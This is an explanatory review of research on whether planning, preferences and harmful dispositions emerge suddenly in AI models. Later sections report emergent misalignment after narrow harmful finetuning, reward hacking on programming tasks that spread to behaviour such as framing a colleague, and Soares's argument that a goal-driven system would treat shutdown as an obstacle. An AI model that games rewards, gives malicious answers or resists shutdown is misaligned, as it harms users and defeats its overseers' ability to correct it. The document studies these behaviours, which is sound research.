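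For each square, a probe read the numbers that the agent stored for that part of the grid and predicted the value. Because "never" is correct for most squares, Bush and colleagues averaged the probes' scores over the five values, so that "never" counted no more than "left". For box pushes, probes that read a three-by-three patch of the agent's second layer scored about 0.95, while probes that read the same patch of the visible board scored about 0.52. The agent's internal activity therefore contained much more information about future pushes than the nearby squares did. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the decoded values usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In one level, the agent's first route for a box was short but would have blocked a corridor the agent needed, and the agent replaced it with a longer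 route before acting.

To test whether the patterns found by the probe affect the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's activity at squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. When they tried to change the agent's path by intervening at the last layer, 99% of attempts succeeded, against 28% with random patterns of similar size. When they tried to change a box's route, 81% succeeded, against 4%. The box results were weaker at the first layer, at 56% against 32%.

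The method also improved the agent's play. In 200 levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent failed every time if it had to move at once, but solved most of them after standing still for a few steps. Adding the right plan to its internal activity let it solve many of these levels without the wait. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the plans shown by the decoded arrows.

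To find out when the ability to plan developed, Bush and colleagues examined copies of the agent saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. They trained new probes for each copy, because the values a probe should predict depend on how that copy behaves. They also gave each copy 1,000 levels of medium difficulty and counted how many more it solved when it first had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation.

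The probe scores rose early and then improved slowly. After 50 million moves, a fifth of the way through training, they were still somewhat below those of the finished agent. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time during the same early period, but did so reliably only once the two kinds of information were well formed. Most of the change was quick relative to the whole run. But even a change lasting 5 million moves, or 2% of the run, would have spanned several saved copies, some of them with partly formed plans.

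Many things improve early in training, so two of them can rise together without one causing the other. Bush and colleagues therefore also measured how much the decoded plan improved during the five idle steps. Copies whose plans improved more while they waited also solved more extra levels, which is better evidence that the plans produced the benefit. Part of the delay in the benefit could come from the scoring, which counts a level as solved only when all four boxes are in place.

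A low probe score early in training could reflect erratic play as well as the absence of a plan, because a copy that still moves erratically has no settled future moves for a probe to predict. The team also ran its route-changing experiments on the finished agent, not on the saved copies. The results therefore show when the information became decodable and when extra thinking began to help, but not when the agent began using that information to choose its moves.

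### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with scale in Qwen-3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B), and also tested the behaviour of a 32B model. They define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-in that suits the word.

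When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin on reading "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This is forward planning, but the representation has not shaped the word in between, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant", and to write "an" it must have already chosen "accountant", or at least a word that starts with a vowel sound. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 353 of which called for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

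The study examined the models with transcoders, small networks that break a model's activity down into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. In the 14B model, the request about financial records activated features for accountants. The accountant features activated features that favour words beginning with "acc", which in turn activated features that favour "an". The model wrote "an" before any part of "accountant".

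| Model size | How often it chooses "an" when "an" is right | Planning features active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, and more often with size | Many when the model is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether the model is right or wrong |

The planning features also partly caused the models to choose "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched the features off in cases a model had got right, it became less likely to choose "an". When they multiplied the features' activations by five in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have had much of the mechanism already, but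 often failed to activate it strongly enough.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant feature favours "an" directly, just because the two often go together in text. When they boosted the feature while holding all the other features fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of the feature's usual effect must pass through the intermediate steps.

Planning, as measured by the choice of article, grew smoothly between 1.7B and 14B, though only two sizes lie between them. This measure counts only the top-ranked answer, as multiple-choice scoring does, so it may miss some progress between the two smallest sizes, where the results were flat.

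When planning appears also depends on the task. In a second test, the models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where they had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. The 4B model scored slightly below chance on "is", and the 8B model was perfect. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they produced the right number after either verb, even when that meant writing "there are 1 dog". But they did not use the answer before writing it down. In a Spanish version, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time.

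Further training mattered as well as scale. Hanna and Ameisen also tested base models of the same sizes, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an" but never became good at choosing "is", although they could also do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suspect this is because the examples with "a" and "an" resemble ordinary text, while the further training includes a lot of mathematics. Further training can therefore give a model one kind of planning without making it larger, while slightly weakening another.

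They conclude that planning abilities develop piecemeal. A large model plans in more situations than a small one, but it uses different mechanisms in different tasks, and it learns to plan first where planning most reduces its loss. They also suggest why planning in language models might come late. If a model fails to predict "an" during training on text, the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant" next. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from the results of its earlier choices, as the Sokoban agent did after each bad push, so it may face more pressure to plan. Comparing a game with grammar cannot test this explanation properly, but the explanation implies that when planning appears can depend on how developers train a model as well as how much they train it.

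### Planning a rhyme

A poet writing a rhyming couplet can plan over a longer distance, by choosing the last word of a line first and building the rest of the line around it. The best-known evidence that a model does this comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

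Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning it in advance. Features that respond near the end of a line became active partway through the second line and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first.

They then weakened the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by the paper's definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each new line and compared how well the new line and the original one led up to the new rhyme. With the new rhyme still strengthened, the models completed both lines with a word that fitted the new rhyme equally often, so the new line's changed wording was no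 better as a lead-in.

The largest models showed some signs of planning short phrases. A feature for "night" sometimes became active before "in the", as though the model had prepared the whole phrase "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while models continued ordinary stories, larger models showed planning in more of their continuations. But even at 14B, only about 10% of continuations contained the intended word, made sense up to that point and had a lead-in that suited the word.

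Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used similar poems in *What's the plan?* and reached a very different conclusion. They tested 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and called implicit planning a universal mechanism that starts from 1 billion. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between first lines ending in one and those ending in the other. Adding this difference at a single token near the end of a first line made the model switch rhymes, in most cases about as often as it normally rhymed correctly. It also changed the words before the rhyme. For example, a line that had ended with "true joy will sing" instead ended with "bathed in a golden light".

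They tested the lead-in by deleting the first line and the final word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance would predict, which is evidence that the second line was already leading towards the rhyme. Some of the effect might come from the poem's subject, however, since a first line ending in "night" makes a second line about light more likely whether or not the model plans.

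The gap between 1B and "seldom at 14B" exists largely because the studies used different standards of proof. Maar and colleagues asked whether the lead-in favoured the rhyme more than chance. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a line written for a new rhyme suited that rhyme better than a line written for the old one did. This is harder to show, so a model could pass the first test but fail the second.

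### Where the rhyme is stored

Changing the last word of the first line has another weakness as a test of planning. If a model ignores the rhyme until the end of the second line and then looks back at the first line for a word to rhyme with, replacing "fright" with "fear" in its activity will change the rhyme even though the model never planned one. Information at the line break after "fright" is more revealing. A line break has no sound of its own, so if the activity there carries information about the rhyme, the model must have put that information there before starting the next line.

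In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families: Qwen-3 up to 32B, Gemma-3 up to 27B and Llama-3 up to 70B. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that a model would eventually write, and measured how much better the probes did at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose steadily with size, from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B, but clearly positive in the largest models. By this measure, planning information grew with scale in all three families.

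They then replaced a model's activity at one of the two places with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme. The results below are for Gemma-3, with activity replaced at every layer.

| Gemma-3 size | Switches after a change at the last word | Switches after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 37% | 1% |
| 4B | 78% | 0% |
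| 12B | 90% | 0% |
| 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3 27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. No other model did this. In Qwen-3, changes at the last word succeeded steadily more often as model size increased, from 1% of the time at 0.6B to 76% at 32B, while changes at the line break never succeeded more than 7% of the time. Even Llama-3 70B relied on the last word throughout. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why Gemma-3 27B is different, and Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is its design or its training.

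Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3 27B carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the outputs of the one, two or three most relevant heads had almost no effect, but replacing all five switched 46% of the lines. The mechanism therefore has something like a threshold. If the 12B model had a partly formed version of it, this test could still give 0%, and the jump between 12B and 27B would look sharper than the underlying difference.

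The jump is large, and a probe that improves smoothly would not have revealed it. But Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of poems, with 20 completions for each, and they had no Gemma-3 model between 12B and 27B. Like other comparisons across scale, this one cannot show when a change happened within a single network. Gemma-3 27B may only be copying the rhyming sound to a more convenient place. Ma and Rui did not test whether the information at the line break also shapes the words that lead up to the rhyme, which is what Hanna and Ameisen mean by backward planning.

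### Three dates for one ability

The studies give a different date for each criterion.

| Case | Information present | Causal use | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent, during training | Mostly early in the first 50 million of 250 million moves | Tested only in the finished agent | Benefit from extra thinking begins in the same early period |
| Qwen-3, choosing "an" | Some by 4B | By 4B | Reliable at 14B |
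| Gemma-3, rhyme at the line break | 1B | 27B | Not measured in this study |
| Llama-3, rhyme at the line break | By 70B | Not found up to 70B | Not measured in this study |

Whether planning appeared suddenly in Gemma-3 depends on how planning is defined. If decodable information is enough, planning had begun by 1B and then grew smoothly. If the model must causally use that information at the line break, planning appeared abruptly somewhere between 12B and 27B. Both descriptions are correct for the same four models. Training more models of intermediate size would help locate the jump but would not settle which definition to use.

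Decodable information is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for when wanting began. An interpretationist has no reason to credit a model with a plan because of information it never uses. Butlin's account requires causal use, since searching ahead must guide the choice of action. Reliable success is closer to what an interpretationist needs, but a model that looks back for its rhyme can succeed as well as one that planned the rhyme. The two would differ only in how they wrote the rest of the line.

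## Have preferences and harmful dispositions appeared suddenly?

As language models have grown, their choices between outcomes have become more consistent, apparently without a jump. Harmful behaviour, by contrast, has sometimes spread through a model within a few steps of further training. Both lines of research measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They are therefore more relevant to wanting than research on planning is, because a system could plan well without tending towards any particular end.

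### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 chat models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" for the outcome it preferred. They asked each question several times, in both orders, and counted a model that chose the kayak in 70% of its answers as having a 70% preference for it.

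They then tried to summarise each model's answers with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because the same question can get different answers, they let the utility of each outcome vary around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ turns a gap, measured in units of noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 84%, and a gap of 2 about 98%. A program finds the averages and spreads that best match the answers. If the model's choices really follow one scale, the fitted numbers should also predict its answers to pairs left out of the fitting.

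A preference cycle is a sign that a model's choices don't fit a consistent ranking. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of average values for the three options can reproduce all three choices. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the accuracy of the utility function "steadily increases" with scale, while the chance of a preference cycle "decreases sharply", to below 1% in the largest models. Probes trained to read utilities from a model's internal activity also did better on larger models. In scenarios where one state makes another more likely, larger models tended to value the earlier state according to what it led to, as someone who wants a promotion values hard work. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save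 from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

Developers probably did not intend some of the rankings. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

### Two curves, possibly one trend

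A steady rise in one measure and a sharp fall in another can both come from the same gradual improvement. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes, with equal distances between neighbours, and each comparison is subject to fresh noise. As that distance grows relative to the noise, the choices change as follows.

| Gap between neighbours, in units of noise | Chance of choosing the higher-ranked of two neighbours | Chance of a cycle |
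|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 1 | 84% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.05% |

The gap grows by the same amount from each row to the next. The chance of a correct choice rises quickly and then levels off, while the chance of a cycle drops by about a third in the first step and by a factor of ten in the last. A cycle requires a mistake about the two outcomes furthest apart or mistakes about both neighbouring pairs, so cycles become rare much faster than single mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues also plotted the logarithm of the cycle probability, which makes the last steps look like the largest.

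This calculation shows that a smooth change could produce the sharp fall, but not that the change was smooth. The 23 models came from several developers and differed in size, training data and further training. Mazeika and colleagues ordered them by their scores on MMLU, the exam on which models score no better than chance until their loss is low enough. They tested only finished models, so their results don't show when any single model began to have consistent preferences.

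The handling of option order may also affect what preferences the smallest models seem to have. Some models keep answering "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference under a forced choice, and they average over both orders, which turns it into a 50% preference. The utility functions fit much better after this adjustment, which supports their interpretation for models that answer most other questions by content. But a model that answered "A" to nearly everything might have no preferences at all, and averaging would record it as indifferent between hundreds of outcomes. Larger models may therefore seem to have stronger preferences partly because they are better able to answer the question.

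### Do the choices fit a single ranking?

The basic finding has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: lives saved in different countries, lives saved among followers of different religions, animals saved, and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, and at least 88% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

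Critics doubt that a good fit means much. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out that one can always fit numbers to a fixed set of choices, and argue that real values should also carry over to new cases. For example, a model that would rather save a small forest than receive a prize should choose the forest at least as often when the forest is larger.

Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders" of this kind from the statements that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Each had seven rungs, from the weakest version of the outcome to the strongest. Models compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. The seven comparisons between a ladder and one statement counted as coherent only if the model's rate of choosing the ladder never fell from one rung to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these sets passed. But when models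 compared two rungs directly, their answers matched the intended order 97% of the time. A model could therefore rank rung 5 above rung 4 in a direct comparison and still choose rung 4 more often when each was compared with the same third statement.

The failures were mostly local reversals in rates that moved in the right direction overall, which explains how a utility function can fit well despite contradictions. Larger models did not reliably avoid them. With reasoning off, the small, medium and standard versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time. With reasoning on, they passed 58%, 74% and 59% of the time. Turning on reasoning raised the small version's pass rate more than moving to either larger version did. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size.

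A model that rejected every rung of a ladder would still pass, because a set fails only if the rate falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its curves were notably flat, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity to what the ladders varied. A version of GLM-4.5 with no further training had the lowest score, 10%, while the further-trained version scored 80% with reasoning off. These two figures aren't directly comparable as a measure of the effect of further training, because the researchers scored the first version from its probabilities instead of its answers, and probabilities can dip slightly where answers stay the same.

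Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suspect that some models have several rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people a runaway car might hit, US city populations, and isotope half-lives. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

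The researchers tested whether noise around one ranking could explain such results by checking whether the choices followed a rule. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking follow this rule if the noise is of the same kind for every item. Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule more often than chance allows, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed.

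That result alone doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose utility functions allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 3 for A and 0.3 for the others, the model chooses A over B 63% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C only 75% of the time, which breaks the rule. But such a model would still choose the outcome with the higher average more than half the time in every pair, so it could not produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

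Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings. The effective number of rankings needed to explain a language model's answers to the car dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for choices collected from many people. If a language model has several rankings, its preferences may have no single starting point, since training could have added the rankings at different times. However, it also took 4.9 rankings to explain one model's answers about city populations, which don't involve values. The rankings may therefore sometimes be different ways of guessing, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

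### Preferences that make no difference to the work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's fitted preferences help explain its behavior outside the questionnaire. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from.

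Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to do better, since work done after an explicit appeal for effort won 77% of the time against work done without one.

Several explanations of this are consistent with the models having preferences. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, so a model might work equally hard whichever outcome it prefers. It might also treat the sponsor's promise as fiction, or the differences between outcomes might be too small to affect its work. Stronger contrasts did have an effect. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the work was judged better than work with no promised outcome only 40% of the time. But the researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect need not come from the models' own rankings.

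Other results also suggest a gap between what models say they would choose and what they do. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Yamin and colleagues found that the preferences models reveal through their behaviour are only moderately coherent, and Huang and colleagues found that models' behaviour often departs from their stated values. An interpretationist should therefore be cautious about treating the fitted utilities as desires. The utilities predict answers to forced choices very well, but a desire should also predict behaviour in other circumstances, and the writing experiment found no sign that the utilities do.

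### Narrow training, broad harm

Researchers have studied harmful dispositions more closely during training itself. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as what happens when further training on a narrow undesirable behaviour makes a model misbehave far outside that area. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it by accident when they trained models, including GPT-4o, on code with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Control training on similar data without the harmful element did not have this effect.

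The usual test for misalignment uses eight harmless, open-ended questions. Researchers collect many answers to each, and a second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the main result is the share of misaligned answers. Because this measure relies on cutoffs, it can exaggerate a change.

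Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also looked for a sudden change inside the model. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only a small add-on, which in its simplest form pushes the model's internal activity in a single direction. They followed this direction through training and reported that it turned sharply over a short stretch, and that the model's harmful behaviour rose at about the same point.

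If that pattern is general, it would be the clearest case so far of a disposition that begins suddenly, because an internal change would mark the moment when behaviour changes. Later work has found stronger evidence for the rapid change in behaviour than for the internal marker.

### How quickly does the harm arrive?

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, saved a 7-billion-parameter model every two steps while training it on incorrect medical answers or incorrect mathematics. They used continuous scores from 0 to 100 instead of a pass mark. With medical data, the score for malicious answers began to rise at steps 14 to 16, within the first 4% of training. By step 20 it had reached 31 when the errors were mild and 47 when they were severe. The model's tendency to invent facts had begun to rise at step 2.

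The rise is sudden on the scale of the whole run, but two or three saved copies fall between its start and step 20, and Park and colleagues describe the rise in malicious answers as more gradual than the rise in invented facts. Their untested explanation is that a model can already make things up, whereas giving malicious answers requires undoing more of its safety training. An average score also doesn't show whether every answer became somewhat worse or a few became much worse. With the mathematical data, the score for malicious answers stayed below 1 throughout, although the model invented facts much more often.

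Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that broad misalignment emerged late in training, after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task. They recommend stopping training earlier, which they say can prevent the misalignment. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently across random starts, and larger models were more susceptible.

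One finding gives the timing as a share of all training steps, and the other gives it relative to progress on the narrow task. A model could reach both points at once if it learned the narrow task within a few steps. Differences in the models and data could also explain the disagreement. Either way, when a harmful disposition appears depends heavily on the training set-up, as the timing of grokking does.

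Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the whole pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the sequence in the other order. The first round of risky training raised the rate of misaligned answers almost at once. Safe training then seemed to remove the misalignment within about 40 examples, and the effect seemed to last, because a second round of risky training hardly changed the model. This would be hysteresis, since the disposition was easy to create once and hard to create again.

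The apparent cure came largely from the training data, in which the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Their title echoes the earlier argument that emergent abilities are a mirage, but this false transition came from an irrelevant difference between two sets of training examples, not from scoring.

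They also looked for the internal turn. Following Turner and colleagues, they compared the path of the add-on's direction over the five steps before a given step with its path over the five steps after. A value of −1 means that the direction moved in a straight line, and +1 means that it doubled back. The value spiked around step 200 in the first round of risky training, but it did not spike in later rounds, even though the model's behaviour changed again. The spike therefore can't serve as a general marker of when the disposition begins, because the same change in behaviour can occur without it.

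Rao and colleagues tested one model and mostly one kind of advice, so their results don't show that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own networks. The results do undermine the idea that a model must go through a sharp turn to become harmful. They cast little doubt on the rapid onset, since the first round of harmful training still worked quickly.

### Does the harm spread in a predictable way?

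Training a model on bad medical advice can affect its answers on other subjects. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, argue that the general solution is more stable and gives a lower loss. They find that models trained on different harmful data come to represent misalignment along a shared direction. Their argument resembles the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, in which training also ends up favouring the general rule.

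In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread is more limited and depends on the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the harmful examples. After the harmful training, models gave the most harmful answers to prompts that had been close to the examples. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. In the models without harmful training, it was −0.07.

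The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts single answers. Li and colleagues computed it from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, and reported the layer of each network where the relationship was strongest, though they found a similar pattern across many layers. The answers were also scored by a language model, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.6) with those of human scorers.

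Their experiments on format are harder to explain away. When they rewrote harmful advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the share of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Directions taken from models trained on medical and on financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The figure for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more harmful. So the shared direction that Soligo and colleagues found may be specific to data sets written in similar ways.

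Distance in the original model predicts which prompts the harmful training will affect, but not at which step, so it doesn't show whether the change is sudden. A change can be both predictable and sudden, as when water boils. Li and colleagues challenge the other half of what Wei and colleagues meant by emergence, that nobody could have foreseen the result from what came before.

### Learning to cheat

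In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, instead studied a model that could find its own way to misbehave. They used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where it could get the reward without solving the problem, a behavior called reward hacking. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to programming.

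Learning from reward can easily produce a steep curve. If a model cheats with probability *p* and cheating always earns more than honest work, then in the simplest version of such learning, with one adjustable parameter, *p* grows in proportion to *p*²(1 − *p*)². Nearly half of the time *p* takes to rise from 1% to 50% passes before it reaches 2%, and almost nine-tenths passes before it reaches about 10%. Cheating appears to take off even though the learning rule never changes. If broad misalignment follows cheating, it could rise in the same way.

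In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the finding holds outside Anthropic. They used four open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In one set-up, the prompt described the available cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat under most settings. In another, the team first trained the models on invented documents about such cheats and then left the cheats out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

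Broad misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. The highest combined score in the second set-up, an average over six tests, was 12.8%. That model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, and averaged about 2% on the other five. A second training run of the same model with a different random start scored 10% overall and 39% on the framing test. When the team accidentally combined the two set-ups, three models became more misaligned and the largest became less so.

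In two of the four models, the combined score also rose significantly after training on the invented documents, before any reinforcement learning. In the original study, MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such rise. Some of the misalignment in those two models therefore came from training on documents about cheating.

Golechha and colleagues reported measurements of misalignment throughout training for only one run. For the others, they used a single checkpoint from soon after cheating had peaked, which can show that misalignment was present but not how quickly it developed. One run of the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped, so if a disposition to cheat is a kind of wanting, that wanting began and then ended during training.

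### Harmful answers and harmful goals

A model could give a harmful answer because it has a goal of causing harm, because it is imitating a harmful character, or because it is extending a style of bad advice to similar questions. The tests record only the answer, so they can't distinguish between these causes.

Some evidence counts against the models having a general goal of causing harm. Li and colleagues compared their harmfully trained models with ordinary models told to play an evil character. The role-playing models gave harmful answers regardless of how similar the question was to the training examples, but the trained models did so less often as the questions became less similar. A model that wanted to do harm would presumably look for opportunities wherever they arose. Rao and colleagues' model became more likely to answer harmless questions harmfully, but on a standard test it was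 not much more willing to help with openly harmful requests.

Theories of wanting give another reason to treat the experiments separately. Most of the harmful training was supervised, which on Butlin's account doesn't give a model goals. Learning to cheat for reward is much more likely to do so, because the model's own actions determined its reward. But the goal would be to pass the programming tests. Training never rewarded the models for framing a colleague, so even a model that learned to want the reward need not want to frame anyone.

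## Does being able to pursue a goal amount to wanting it?

On most accounts, being able to pursue a goal is different from wanting it, but the two may be hard to separate in a system that succeeds at long and unpredictable tasks. A locksmith has the capacity to open her neighbour's front door but no propensity to. Most records of how models improve measure capacities. If wanting is mainly a matter of propensity, a sudden jump in such a record might be no evidence of when wanting began.

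### Skill at long tasks

In 2023 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that skill at long tasks and want-like behaviour are nearly the same fact. Language models at the time were bad at large engineering projects and at writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. They also didn't seem to want much. Soares thought that neither observation should surprise anyone who had made the other. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

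1. A long task in the real world brings obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A plan with a branch for every possible surprise would be too big to write.
2. A system that switched to a new target whenever it met an obstacle would rarely reach the target it started with.
3. A system that reliably completes long tasks must therefore keep turning back towards some target, whatever gets in its way.
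4. To want an outcome, in the behavioural sense Soares has in mind, is to bring it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
5. So a system that reliably completes long tasks wants something, in that sense.

Step 4 defines wanting without mentioning feeling or internal machinery, much as interpretationism does. Soares illustrates it with an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals. Soares admits that this definition makes the conclusion almost a tautology. The first three steps contain the claims about the world, and the third is the easiest to doubt, because whatever turns the system back towards its target might be outside the model.

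Soares adds that want-like behaviour comes in degrees, so on his view a model that gradually got better at long tasks would also gradually come to want things. He also thinks that what a model wants need not be what training rewarded. For example, evolution gave people a taste for good meals and admiring friends, which helped our ancestors have more descendants, but people later invented contraception. If so, success at long tasks would show that a model wants something, but not what it wants.

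### Where is the wanting?

Suppose the model in the maze is a language model, and a small program does the walking. At each junction, the program sends the model a description of the view and a question about which turn is best for reaching the target, then follows the answer. If researchers block a corridor, the model's next answer takes the blockage into account, and the program still reaches the target. If someone then replaces "the target" with "the exit" in the question, the model guides the program to the exit just as well, and nothing suggests that the model would rather go elsewhere.

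The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares that a system that can say which action best leads to X need not want X, since it might do equally well when asked about Y. Nor does it need a complete plan in advance, because someone can ask it again whenever something unexpected happens. Christiano allowed that one could define wanting so that a model wants whatever its prompt asks for, but then anyone could change what it wants by changing the prompt. Soares had also warned that a system skilled at removing obstacles would treat attempts to shut it down as one more obstacle. Christiano replied that this warning holds only for a stronger kind of wanting, one that people cannot control so easily.

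Soares's defenders answered that he had claimed only that a system good at pursuing X must want something, not that it must want X. The model in the maze might want to answer questions well. That reply saves the argument but makes it much weaker, because wanting to answer questions well gives no reason to expect the model to do anything about the maze when nobody asks.

The disagreement is partly about where to draw the boundary of the system, one of the choices that Abel and colleagues think every judgement of agency depends on. Nothing in the example wants the target if the system is only the model, but if it also includes the walking program and the prompt, then the system does want the target, and began to want it when a person typed the question, perhaps months after training ended.

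Another critic brought up chess programs, which plan many moves ahead and win against almost any play, but do nothing if the opponent turns the board over. If such a program wants to win in Soares's sense, we can infer very little from that about what it will do away from the board. If it doesn't, then long-range planning doesn't require wanting.

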